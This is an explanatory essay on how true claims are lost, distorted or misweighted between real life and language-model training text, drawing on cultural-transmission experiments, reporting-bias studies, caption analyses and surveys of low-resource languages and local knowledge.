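# Which truths go missing from web text, and what that does to language models

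## How a true claim reaches training text, and where it can be lost

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their factual content from a corpus, a very large body of text that developers gather mostly from the public web. People wrote most of that text. They recorded what seemed worth recording, repeated what they remembered or liked, and left out the rest. Selection is any process that makes some claims more likely than others to be written down, to spread or to last. It often favours true claims, since people check things and correct one another. It also favours claims that are vivid or that come from someone famous, whether or not they are true.

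No single field has studied every stage at which true claims are selected or lost. Psychologists have measured how stories change as people retell them, linguists have compared what people write with what happens, and computer scientists have tested what models learn from the resulting text. Any conclusion about the whole process is partly an inference from combining these findings, even where each finding is solid.

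### Six stages

Suppose a gardener puts crushed eggshells, a popular slug remedy, around half of her lettuces and leaves the other half bare. By June the slugs have eaten both halves equally. She can now truthfully claim that the eggshells made no difference in her garden that spring.

Before that claim can influence a language model, somebody has to learn it, and most gardeners who use eggshells don't leave half the bed without them for comparison. Then somebody has to write it down. Our gardener may only tell a neighbour, because a failed remedy hardly seems worth reporting. Other people have to repeat the claim, or it stays a single forum post while "eggshells keep slugs away" spreads through lists of garden tips. A publisher or website has to keep it, but editors cut material and forums close. A crawler, the program that follows links and saves the pages it finds, has to reach the page,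 which it cannot do if the forum requires a login. Finally, the page has to pass a filter, the software developers use to discard duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on some measure of quality.

Small differences at these stages multiply. If true claims pass each of the six stages with probability 0.5, and an equal number of false rivals pass each with probability 0.6, about one in 64 of the true claims gets through, against one in 21 of the rivals. The rivals end up about three times as common, even though the probabilities differ by only 0.1 at each stage. These numbers are invented. In practice, the stages depend on one another, and repetition can add many copies of a claim, so the real ratio could be far larger or could favor the true claims.

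### Why people copy some claims and not others

The field of cultural evolution studies the stage at which people repeat one another. It treats culture as changing by broadly Darwinian rules: ideas vary, some spread better than others, and people inherit them from those they learn from. "Culture" here mostly means information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) presents as typical a definition by Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two founders of the field, which covers information that people acquire from others through teaching, imitation and other social learning, and that can affect their behaviour.

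People do not copy at random, and researchers call each regular departure from randomness a transmission bias. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that "bias" is a purely statistical term here and does not imply fault. Three of these biases matter most for text.

Content bias is the tendency to pass on some ideas more than others because of their content. The usual examples are emotionally striking material and news about other people's relationships. A lively falsehood can therefore spread much further than a dull truth, even if both start out equally common.

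Prestige bias is a preference for copying people whom others respect or attend to, such as politicians and celebrities. Ideas copied this way spread because of who holds them, whatever their content.

Conformity bias means copying the most common version more often than its share alone would predict. Suppose 60 out of 100 gardeners use eggshells. A newcomer who copies one of the 100 at random will use eggshells with probability 0.6, so on average the share stays the same. A newcomer with conformity bias might use them with probability 0.75, so the majority grows.

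These habits are reasonable, since respected people often know more and majorities are often right. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* (Derex, Edmiston and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which participants followed prestige only when it was a reliable sign of success and they had no direct information about who was succeeding. The habits mislead people when the respected person or the majority is wrong, and a reader of web text usually can't tell when that has happened.

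### The transmission chain

Much of what researchers know about content bias comes from the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the children's game of telephone. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) describe the usual design in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. One participant reads or hears some material and later recalls it. The next participant receives only that recollection and recalls it in turn, and so on. The experimenter runs several chains from the same original, because a change that appears in most of them suggests a shared tendency rather than one person's lapse.

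Bartlett's material shrank quickly as participants kept the gist and lost the details, and they changed what remained to fit what they already knew. English readers of Native American folk tales dropped the supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with more familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that remembering is mostly reconstruction. Folk tales still survived better than his other texts, and he thought this was because people already know how a tale is supposed to go. The method was popular for about two decades, fell out of favour, and came back around 2000 with tighter controls. Mesoudi and Whiten report that the newer studies largely support Bartlett's findings.

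To isolate the effect of content, Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, gave chains of participants one of two versions of a short story about a disease outbreak in a fictional hospital. The versions were identical except that one traced the outbreak to contaminated faeces in the toilets and the other said the disease passed by touch. Coders then checked each retelling for nine items, including the name of the disease and the number of cases. Any difference in how well these items survived between the two sets of chains must come from the altered detail or from chance.

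Results from chain experiments apply best to the parts of the web that people rewrite in their own words, and less well to reposts and quotations. Acerbi divides transmission into three phases: a person chooses to take something in, remembers and reproduces it, and chooses to pass it on. The standard chain tests only the second phase, but someone who shares an article online doesn't need to remember it and may not even have understood it. In Acerbi's own experiments, details about threats had an advantage in retelling but none in sharing. People outside the laboratory also usually hear a claim from several sources, and Derex and colleagues cite work in which a message survived better when participants learned it from two people than when they learned it twice from one.

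When researchers asked language models to summarise the stories used in laboratory chain experiments, the summaries showed many of the same content biases found in those experiments. Derex and colleagues infer that ordinary human writing contains these biases too. That is a reasonable reading, though a model's later training in how to summarise could leave a similar pattern.

### Truths that change on the way

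The gardener's claim can also change as people pass it on. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) had people pass information about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, from one person to the next in open conversation. They ran 15 chains of up to ten people and tracked 61 units of information. In a chain they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the last, all distorted. Participants also introduced seven new units along the way, two of which lasted to the end.

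Across all the chains, losses were heavy at first, and then a unit's chance of disappearing settled at about 0.2 per step. At that rate, half of the remaining units are gone in roughly three steps. Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference in this rate between the kinds of information they coded, so a good deal of the loss may be attrition that doesn't favor one kind over another. Attrition still hurts rare claims most, because a claim with only one carrier is lost if that person doesn't pass it on.

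Cultural attraction theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber founded, focuses on how ideas change as people pass them on. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, contrast baby names with the story of Cinderella. Parents choose an existing name and copy it exactly, so names become more or less common through selection. Each narrator of Cinderella rebuilds the story instead of repeating it word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep recurring, perhaps because they are easy to remember. An attractor is a form that such rebuilding tends towards. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, quotes Sperber's warning that an attractor is a statistical pattern, not a cause. The causes, whether in memory or in the environment, remain to be found.

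A transmission chain can have several attractors. In *Biases in cultural transmission of information about a minimal ingroup*, participants passed along information about how common various traits were in their own group and in another. By the tenth generation, the figures had gathered around four points, including one where about half of each group had the trait, and a chain's starting figures strongly predicted its final ones. The analysis was exploratory, but it illustrates the theory's prediction that precise values drift to a few convenient ones.

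Some attraction theorists use "attraction" for any directional change, including selection. Acerbi and Mesoudi prefer a narrower sense, in which the content itself changes. They treat selection and attraction as two ends of a continuum, and researchers have to measure the balance in each case. The narrower sense is more useful for following a true claim. Selection needs competing versions and changes only how common each one is. If everyone alters a claim in the same direction, though, the original can disappear through attraction even if it had no competitors and nobody preferred another version. For example, "In my garden, that spring, the eggshells made no difference" becomes "eggshells don't work", which may be false in a drier garden.

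Chains of language models lose qualifications in a similar way. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a 195-word news article about library renovations through 100 successive calls to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, and repeated the chain 100 times. Of the 26 facts and phrases they tracked, about nine survived on average, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The name of the city always survived. Hedges had a half-life of one step, often shorter than that of the statements they qualified, so a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" could end up as a plain assertion. Ghafouri and Ferrara infer this increase in certainty from the different survival rates. When they measured tone directly, in ten texts on artificial sweeteners, heavily hedged texts became firmer, but the most assertive ones became milder, and all ten converged on moderate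 confidence. The experiment covers one model and one way of relaying text. The instruction to the model asked for "the important parts", which invites cutting, and a different instruction might well have spared more of the hedges.

### Predicting text is not judging truth

Once the text has passed the last filter, pretraining begins. In this long first phase of training, the model learns to predict the corpus. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. A shorter phase called post-training then shapes how the model answers questions.

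The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that after the words "a ring of eggshells will", 70 of every 100 passages continue with "keep slugs away" and 30 with "make no difference", and treat each continuation as one token. A model that assigns them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, the lowest possible. A model that assigns 0.1 and 0.9 has an average penalty of 1.64, even if eggshells don't stop slugs, because the penalty depends only on the model's probabilities and the text, not on whether the text is true.

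The truth of a claim can still matter indirectly. A model can learn from the surrounding text that reports of garden trials continue differently from lists of handy tips, and an accurate grasp of how things work helps it predict many passages. How strong these indirect effects are is an experimental question, which a later section discusses.

The same gap affects a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Probabilities that match the wording of a corpus are calibrated in this sense only to the extent that the corpus favours true claims over false ones.

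### Absent, outnumbered and misweighted truths

Calling a truth underrepresented means comparing its place in the corpus with some standard, and at least three standards could apply.

An absent truth is a true claim that the corpus does not state. For example, everyone in an office may know that the kitchen tap marked "cold" runs hot, but nobody has ever typed it. Identifying absent truths requires a list of true claims drawn up independently of the corpus, for instance by asking the people in the office. The list has to be selective, because there are endless unwritten truths and hardly anyone will ask about most of them. Searching the corpus for each claim also has to allow for paraphrase, since the same fact may appear in other words.

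If the gardener's finding holds in other gardens too, it is an outnumbered truth, meaning that it appears in the corpus but in fewer passages than a false answer to the same question. Only the relative count matters, so a truth that appears ten thousand times is still outnumbered if the myth appears fifty thousand times. Counting takes some judgement, because a page that debunks the eggshell remedy usually repeats it first.

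A truth can be misweighted even when no one writes anything false. Suppose a commuter train runs late one day in twenty. Passengers post about it mostly when it is late, so nine posts in ten may describe a delay. Anyone who estimated the train's punctuality from these accurate posts would be badly wrong. The baseline is in the railway's log of arrivals, outside the text.

A claim can fail by more than one of these standards, and alteration makes the standards harder to separate. Once a claim loses the qualifier "in my garden, that spring", the careful version is absent and a blunter version is present, perhaps in large numbers. Whether a claim fails also depends on which body of text one counts in. If it is on the public web but missing from the finished corpus, a crawler missed it or a filter removed it. A claim that is also missing from the web was lost earlier, because people never wrote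 it down, never repeated it or did not keep it.

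## Truths that people do not write down

The first truths to go missing are those that nobody writes down. Some facts go unwritten because everybody already knows them. Others are known only to people who cannot put them into words, who publish nothing online, or who have reasons to keep quiet. A language model has a fair chance of recovering the obvious facts, because it can infer them from sentences about other things, but a much worse chance of recovering the rest.

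### Too obvious to say

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described several maxims that people follow in conversation, mostly without noticing. One of them, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the occasion needs and no more. Somebody who introduces a colleague as "a man with two legs" breaks this maxim and leaves listeners wondering why he mentioned it, whereas "a man with one leg" tells them something they wouldn't have assumed. Writing therefore overrepresents exceptions, and anybody who learned about people only from such descriptions would overestimate how many have lost a leg.

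Researchers who built programs to collect general knowledge from text often treated the frequency of a statement as a sign that it was true or typical. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013), written for those researchers, showed how misleading this can be. In a Google collection of phrases from about a trillion words of web text, gathered around 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. Adding "inhaled" and "exhaled" brings the total for breathing to only 1.9 million. Writers mentioned somebody's eyes 18.5 million times and somebody's spleen 47,000 times, though nearly everyone has both. "Was late" appeared fifteen times as often as "was on time".

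For crashes, Gordon and Van Durme could compare the text with official figures for travel in the United States in 2006. The last column here gives the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Miles per crash | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 388,000 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 122,000 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 79.7 million | 603,933 | 7,300 |

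The division is rough, since the text covers more than one year and one country. Even so, a mile on a motorcycle was about 650 times as likely to end in a crash as a mile in a plane, while plane crashes got more than twice as many mentions. All of those mentions could be accurate, but the truth about the relative danger is still misweighted, like the punctuality of the commuter train.

The murder example, which later papers often repeat, is weaker evidence than the crash example. Gordon and Van Durme also used Knext, a program that turns sentences into general claims such as "a person may hug a person". Knext's output contains 41,215 instances of breathing and 16,890 of murder, partly because the program discards statements about murder that lack a victim. Which of the two appears more often therefore depends on whether one counts words or claims. Gordon and Van Durme offered their examples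 to show that reporting bias exists. They did not try to estimate how widespread it is, which would require real-world frequencies for many things.

Surprise is only part of their explanation. People also report what they care about, even when it is ordinary. Accounts of a forest fire list the houses and the dead, and few readers ask about the chipmunks. Value and surprise can both affect how often something is mentioned. "Brown hair" appears more often than "red hair", but only by about three to two, far less than the difference in the population. A fact can also be unusual but too trivial to mention, such as a scratch on somebody's left arm. The mixture varies with genre, since sports pages report sport. People also rarely write down what they learned before they could talk or while learning the language, such as that solid objects keep their shape, that nobody can walk through a wall,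 and that whatever is above the table is not below it. Text almost never states the fact about walls, whereas it does mention the spleen, just not in proportion to how common spleens are.

### What language models did with the gap

Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated the comparison with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published statistics to work out how often Americans do or undergo various things in a lifetime, from blinking to dying. They then looked at which verbs the models favoured to complete sentences such as "The person is". The models came closer to the real frequencies than word counts did for some everyday actions, including eating and blinking. They were worse on breathing and thinking, and they gave rare events such as dying even more weight than the word counts did. The word counts scored 2.94 on a measure of distance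 from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match. RoBERTa scored 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 both scored 3.77.

The wording of the prompt explains some of this. Pretraining rewards a model for completing "The person is" with whatever word tends to come next in writing. A model could give "killed" a high score and still state the murder rate correctly if asked. Shwartz and Choi acknowledge that the scores are not frequencies, though researchers often use them as a stand-in for plausibility.

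They also tested whether models could predict the outcomes of events. Given "The man turned on the faucet", an early GPT model wrote that water ran in a steady stream, while the largest GPT-2, under one setting, wrote that the man's blood sprayed everywhere. On questions with two possible causes or effects, the best model chose correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for always giving the more common answer.

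Colour is a cleaner test, because people can report what colour things usually are. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) point out in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332 percent more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's corpus of digitised books. They paid crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours. In the books, writers named the colour more often when the reader could not have guessed it. Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, had a colour word in front of them in 5.6 percent of mentions, compared with 20.3 percent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars.

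The predictions of the text-only models that Paik and colleagues tested matched the word counts from the books more closely than the human ratings. For objects with one typical colour, the average correlation was 0.63 with the word counts and 0.40 with the ratings. The best model picked the right colour for 42.9 percent of these objects, slightly below the 43.9 percent achieved by always choosing the colour that most often precedes the object's name. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, did better than the text-only models after all of them received the same small amount of extra training on the ratings. Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits a model.

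*Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) soon contradicted that conclusion by testing much larger models on the same objects. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 was correct on 82.3 percent of the objects with one typical colour, and Google's largest PaLM on 80.8 percent. The comparison among PaLM's three versions is the most informative, because models within a family generally learn from the same text. Accuracy rose from 53.0 to 73.2 to 80.8 percent as the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) increased from 8 billion to 62 billion to 540 billion. Across all 521 objects, agreement with people also rose, while agreement with the word counts fell a little. Without the worked examples, however, the largest PaLM's accuracy was only 53.0 percent.

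### Captions that leave things out

Pictures do not always supply what text leaves out, because people leave things out of captions too. Somebody who posts a photograph from a stadium is more likely to write "at the game today!" than "a photo of 37 people standing behind a field". Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, a study of vision-language models, which take in both images and text. They searched the captions in LAION, a collection of about two billion captioned web images, for words that would teach four skills, and checked samples by hand. By their estimate, 0.1 percent of captions really describe where one thing is in relation to another, 0.1 percent contain a negation about the picture, 0.2 percent place the picture before or after some event, and 1.7 percent give a count. By comparison, the word "black" occurs in 3.2 percent.

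OpenCLIP models, which learned only from LAION, did badly on matching tests. When shown an image of two household objects and four captions, only one of which gave the right position ("on", "under", "left of" or "right of"), they chose correctly 26 to 31 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing. On negation, most scored about 12 or 13 percent, worse than guessing, because they tended to ignore the "not". Kamath and colleagues compared 32 OpenCLIP models that differed in size and amount of training, and found that more scale improved counting slowly and negation very slightly, but did not help with spatial or temporal questions. Adding captions translated from other languages brought no overall improvement, which suggests that the same omissions occur well beyond English.

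The title claims more than these results support. Several other models in the same tests, whose training data is partly or wholly secret, scored above 90 percent on the spatial questions, and OpenAI's o1 reached 97 percent on the temporal ones. Negation remained hard, with a best score of 65 percent. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Kamath and colleagues established the narrower point that, for one family of models, training on more captions of the usual kind did not teach skills that those captions rarely exercise.

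Their experiment with people is more persuasive about the cause. They asked crowdworkers to caption the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an older caption dataset, two captions in 100 contained a negation and two mentioned before or after. When the instructions asked for all four kinds of information, those numbers rose to 52 and 44. So people were able to write such things but rarely did until the instructions gave them a reason to. Asking for longer captions mostly produced more of what people already tended to mention.

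It is less certain that better captions make better models. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a full training set, so they trained an existing model on 26,000 more examples, 39 percent of which involved counting. Its score on the counting test rose by a fairly small amount, from 49.8 to 54.4 percent. Training on the same amount of ordinary data raised it to 50.7 percent.

### The traces that unstated facts leave

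Larger models recovered the colour of bananas, but larger OpenCLIP models still could not tell left from right. A good part of the explanation was already in Gordon and Van Durme's paper. Facts that nobody bothers to assert still appear in text as presuppositions, things a sentence takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" is only worth saying if dropped glasses often break, and "the tree had no branches" suggests that most trees have some. Even "green banana" is weak evidence that bananas are usually another colour.

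A model has to be able to use such clues. When Shwartz and Choi added sentences like "yet, surprisingly, it didn't" to their test of outcomes, accuracy usually fell, because the models of 2020 handled negation poorly. Larger models may use the clues better. Liu and colleagues mention two other possibilities. The typical colour may appear in longer passages, which a count of two- and three-word phrases misses, or a model may learn that the word "most" in the prompt calls for the usual colour. Their data cannot separate these explanations, but in all of them the text contained the fact in some form, and the larger models extracted it.

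The caption "a cat and a dog" doesn't show which animal is on the left, and adding a billion captions like it would not help. The photograph does show this, but OpenCLIP learns by matching whole captions to whole pictures, which it can do quite well without representing left and right. Some researchers blame this training method more than the captions. Kamath and colleagues' comparisons do not rule that out, because the models that scored better differed in both training method and captions. Colour is also easier to learn from scattered examples, because black looks much the same on a shoe and on a horse, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" have almost nothing visible in common.

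If models recover unstated facts from the traces those facts leave in other sentences, the facts most at risk are those that few written sentences depend on. For example, far fewer people write sentences that assume knowledge of how a particular healer examines a patient than sentences that assume familiarity with legs, glasses and trees, which nearly every writer takes for granted.

### Skills and secrets

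The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. A skill is not a claim, so calling it a missing truth stretches the term a little. But the skilled person acts on many truths about which differences matter, and never puts them into sentences.

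Among the Trio, an Indigenous people of the Amazon, healing combines diagnosis, examination, ritual and treatment. According to *Disease concepts and treatment by tribal healers of an Amazonian forest culture*, written inventories of plants cannot preserve this art, which healers pass on only through practice and which often only a few people know. This is the researchers' judgement, and they did not test whether a newcomer could learn from a good written manual. It is plausible, though, because a list that pairs leaves with illnesses would not teach anyone to recognise the illnesses. Video might capture some of what text misses, and Gordon and Van Durme suggested something similar for dull everyday actions such as blinking.

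Confidential knowledge is different because its holders could publish it but choose not to, or the law forbids it. A manufacturer knows how often a part fails, a hospital has its case notes, and a negotiator knows the lowest price she would accept. Kamath and colleagues could not explain why the closed models did so much better on spatial questions, because the companies had not published the training data. Much of the public text about a company's product comes from its marketing department, so the corpus may contain plenty about what the product does and very little about how it fails. Some secrets do become public, since a patent requires the inventor to describe the invention, and lawsuits put internal documents on the public record. It is hard to estimate how much stays hidden, because the people who could list the missing claims are keeping them private. Some unpublished null results,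 which a later section covers, also belong to this group.

### Local knowledge and languages with little text

Many people who know a great deal about their surroundings publish nothing about them. Dennison, who studies AI systems at Cornell University, gives examples from India in the Aeon essay *Holes in the web* (2025). An architect who revives traditional building methods told him she had missed the chance to learn how to make a certain limestone-based brick, because the last artisan who knew had died. In Bengaluru, people restoring the city's old chain of lakes seek advice from elders of the Neeruganti community, which managed the water for centuries and passed on its methods by word of mouth. Such interviews show that these gaps exist. To show how large they are, Dennison cites statistics on languages and medicinal plants, but these need careful interpretation.

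He reports that Hindi, which about 7.5 percent of the world's people speak, accounts for 0.2 percent of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. English accounts for 44 percent. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, a 2026 survey of languages on the internet, estimates that the web as a whole is 20 percent English and 3.8 percent Hindi. Hindi's share of the web is therefore about half its share of speakers, and its share of Common Crawl is nearly forty times smaller than its share of speakers. If both sets of figures are roughly right, the archive is missing a lot of the web's Hindi text, and that loss happens during collection, which a later section discusses.

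Dennison also writes that 88 percent of the world's languages face severe neglect in AI. That figure comes from a 2020 study by Joshi and colleagues, which covered about 2,500 languages, well under half of the total. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated sentences available for each. Almost 74 percent scored below 10, and more than half of those scored zero. The two studies measure different things, so the drop from 88 to 74 percent does not show progress. The largest web collection that Massoud and Ahmadi list includes 1,871 languages, less than a quarter of the number they scored, and a language can be included with very little text.

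The number of speakers explains only part of this. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) counted models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share them. Speaker numbers accounted for about 30 percent of the variation among languages that had at least one model. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, with 31 million. The gaps have grown since 2020. These counts measure what developers have worked on, so they are only indirect evidence of how much people write.

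Some truths are missing from web text for reasons older than the internet. *Oral to Web* (2026) reports that many minority languages of Bangladesh have no standard spelling. As a start, the project behind it recorded and transcribed 107 hours of speech in 40 languages. Where text exists, it may contain little about local life. Most web text in Fongbe, a West African language, is religious material from the Jehovah's Witnesses' site, according to *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026). A model could learn Fongbe grammar from those pages without learning anything about farming in Benin.

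This matters less if the same knowledge is available in a bigger language, but for plants it often seems not to be. Dennison cites a finding that more than 75 percent of 12,495 plant uses were unique to one language. It comes from a study by Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte, who analysed medicinal uses across 236 Indigenous languages in North America, northwest Amazonia and New Guinea. The University of Zurich's summary of the study, *Language Extinction Triggers Loss of Unique Medicinal Knowledge* (2021), applies the 75 percent figure to "the world's" medicinal plant applications, and a later review, *Biocultural diversity and crop improvement*, gives the proportion without naming the regions. The regional qualifier was lost in retelling, as "in my garden, that spring" was.

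A larger study of the Amazon gives a better idea of what remains unwritten. In *The forest of knowledge under global change*, Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte (2026) compiled 90,536 reports of plant use from 700 references published between 1504 and 2023. They linked 74 percent of the uses to a single culture. Gaps in the record partly explain that figure, because a use that two peoples share looks unique if botanists have visited only one of them. Coverage is also very uneven. Five cultures supply 47 percent of the reports, Ecuador has almost twice as many reports as Brazil, and about half of the Amazon's Indigenous groups do not appear in the literature at all. Medicinal uses outnumber food uses by nearly three to one, which surely reflects what botanists found interesting more than how people spend their days.

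The 74 percent also describes uses that somebody wrote down, often in a European language, so a model could in principle learn them. The missing truths are the ones nobody wrote down, and they may not last. *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea* reports that students' knowledge of local birds and plant uses was strongly correlated with their skill in their indigenous language. Most local plant and animal names have no established translation into English or Tok Pisin, the country's common language. Schooling and town life may weaken both the language and the knowledge, so the correlation does not prove that losing one causes the loss of the other.

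### Unwritten claims can be false

An unwritten local claim may still be false. Its absence from the web is evidence about who writes and in which language. Dennison's father had a tumour on his tongue that showed signs of malignancy. He avoided surgery and secretly took a herbal preparation from a traditional doctor, and after several months the tumour had gone. Dennison still doubts that the herbs made it disappear. A single case without a comparison cannot show whether they did, and it is weaker evidence than the gardener had with her eggshells.

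"People in this valley take this root for fever" can be true even if the root has no effect on fever. Cámara-Leret and colleagues counted claims like this one and did not test whether the plants work. *A Cross-Cultural Analysis of Medicinal Plant Utilization among the Four Ethnic Communities*, which records remedies in Jammu and Kashmir, recommends chemical and pharmacological studies to check them. Such studies are slow to happen. The founder of SEVA, an Indian organisation that has documented more than 8,600 local farming and animal-care practices, told Dennison that funders want scientific validation before they will pay, while universities see little reason to do the work and sometimes suggest that SEVA fund it.

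Some unwritten claims probably deserve more trust than others. A farmer who is wrong about where water collects after rain will find out within a season, while a healer whose patients mostly recover anyway may never learn that a remedy does nothing. Nobody knows what share of the 8,600 practices in SEVA's records would pass a fair trial, and training a model on all of them would not reveal it.

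## Content bias and the truths that are hard to retell

People repeat some kinds of written claims more readily than others. Psychologists who study this content bias have mostly looked at negative events, threats, news about other people's dealings, stereotypes, and things that break the ordinary rules of nature. In at least some laboratory retelling experiments, people passed on each of these better than duller material. The evidence from online sharing is more mixed, and it is an inference from either kind of evidence that duller truths go missing from web text.

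### What survives a retelling

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story about a girl on a flight to Australia down 92 chains of four people. Some events were plainly bad, such as sitting near a man with a nasty cold, and some were plainly good, such as a move to business class. The bad events survived better. The story also contained ambiguous moments, such as when the girl sees a man take an old woman's bag and he could be either helping her or stealing it. As the story went down the chain, people increasingly interpreted such moments negatively. Anxious participants did not do this more than others, though the researchers had expected them to.

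*A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, 2006) compared gossip about intense relationships, such as a student's affair with a professor, with information about one person's doings, such as the student oversleeping, or about the physical surroundings. People passed on more of the gossip, and more accurately. In a second experiment, they passed on everyday interactions just as well as gossip, so the advantage seemed to apply to social information in general. A master's thesis from Edinburgh, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), partly repeated the study. Gossip again did best, but the difference between everyday social stories and non-social ones was unclear. A thesis is weak evidence, but it raises a reasonable concern that readers may be remembering the plot, since a story in which two people meet usually has more of one than a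 description of the weather.

An exception to a stereotype can vanish from a story even though the person telling it remembers it well. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, reviews the evidence and finds that people's own memories, if anything, slightly favour details that clash with a stereotype. When the psychologist Yoshihisa Kashima had people pass a story along a chain, clashing details did better in the early retellings, but details that fitted the stereotype survived better over the whole chain. Lyons and Kashima later found that fitting details had this advantage only when participants thought they were telling the story to somebody, plausibly because tellers smooth out whatever might confuse a listener. Surprise helps a fact get into the first report, as with the one-legged man of the previous section, whose missing leg was the thing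 worth mentioning, but it may make the fact less likely to survive when somebody retells the report to people who weren't there.

Mesoudi and Whiten describe chains of retelling in which things that violate a few basic expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls, survived better than ordinary or merely bizarre things. Too many violations spoil the effect, and some later experiments found it only when the strange element helped make the story coherent.

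Two results suggest that dark or lurid content doesn't always survive retelling better than other content. The two versions of the hospital story that Acerbi used to test disgust survived about equally well, perhaps because both described an alarming outbreak and so held people's attention. *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'* (Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues, 2019) found no advantage for moral content in general, but found one for stories of people behaving well.

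Most of these experiments use only one or two stories for each bias, a weakness that adding participants can't fix. With 92 chains, Bebbington and colleagues could be confident that the bad events in their story outlasted the good ones, but a nasty cold may simply be more memorable than a seat upgrade. The case for a negativity bias rests on several teams finding it with different stories.

### Threats, including very unlikely ones

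The truth about a risk depends heavily on the risk's size, so a preference for passing on threats could badly distort it. Blaine and Boyer (2018), in *Origins of sinister rumors*, tested whether people would pass on threats they knew to be improbable. Volunteers read short descriptions of products such as running shoes and hair dye. Two of the eight sentences described a threat (the strap can cause sprained ankles in other sports), two described an ordinary drawback (the fabric may smell), and four were neutral.

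According to a summary by the American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), 25 volunteers chose seven of the sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five rounds. Threats lasted longest, even when the researchers called the harm "rare" or put its probability at 2 percent. When they added benefits that buyers could expect 95 percent of the time, threats still lasted longest, with the benefits close behind. People also wanted to hear more about the unlikely threats 63 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the drawbacks and 34 percent for the likely benefits.

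In this experiment, people passed on whole sentences, so the warning kept the words "2 percent". Someone retelling it in their own words could easily drop the figure.

Acerbi found no such preference in a sharing experiment with 1,200 British adults, whether they imagined posting a story anonymously or to their friends. This may be because Blaine and Boyer's volunteers had to pass something on, whereas Acerbi's could decline, and did so 73 percent of the time in the anonymous condition and 82 percent of the time with friends. People may prefer threats when choosing what to say, without being any more likely to say something at all. However, the odds that Acerbi's participants would share a story were 80 to 90 percent higher for its negative version.

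Boyer himself was on a team that got a contrary result. *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions* (Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues, 2018) found that Americans more often chose to pass on pleasant, calm stories than alarming ones about threats and other people.

The audience probably explains part of the disagreement. According to Stubbersfield's review, people preferred to tell positive stories to strangers and negative ones to friends. In another experiment, negative material had an advantage only when the receiver was absent. People write web pages with no listener present, which should favour bad news, but mostly for strangers, which should favour good news. These experiments don't establish which effect is stronger.

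### What spreads online

The best-known field study is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), in which Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral followed about 126,000 stories on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Independent fact-checkers had judged the stories true, false or mixed. False stories were about 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and they reached more people faster. They were also more novel, and drew replies expressing more surprise and disgust. The researchers found the same pattern after removing automated accounts, so people were responsible for it.

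The sample is limited to rumours contested enough for somebody to check, so it leaves out most routine accurate news. In 2021 Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data, comparing only cascades of the same size (a cascade is one post and all the retweets that descend from it), and most of the differences in shape disappeared. False news spread in much the same way as true news, but its cascades were bigger, as they would be if each person who saw a false story were a bit more likely to pass it on.

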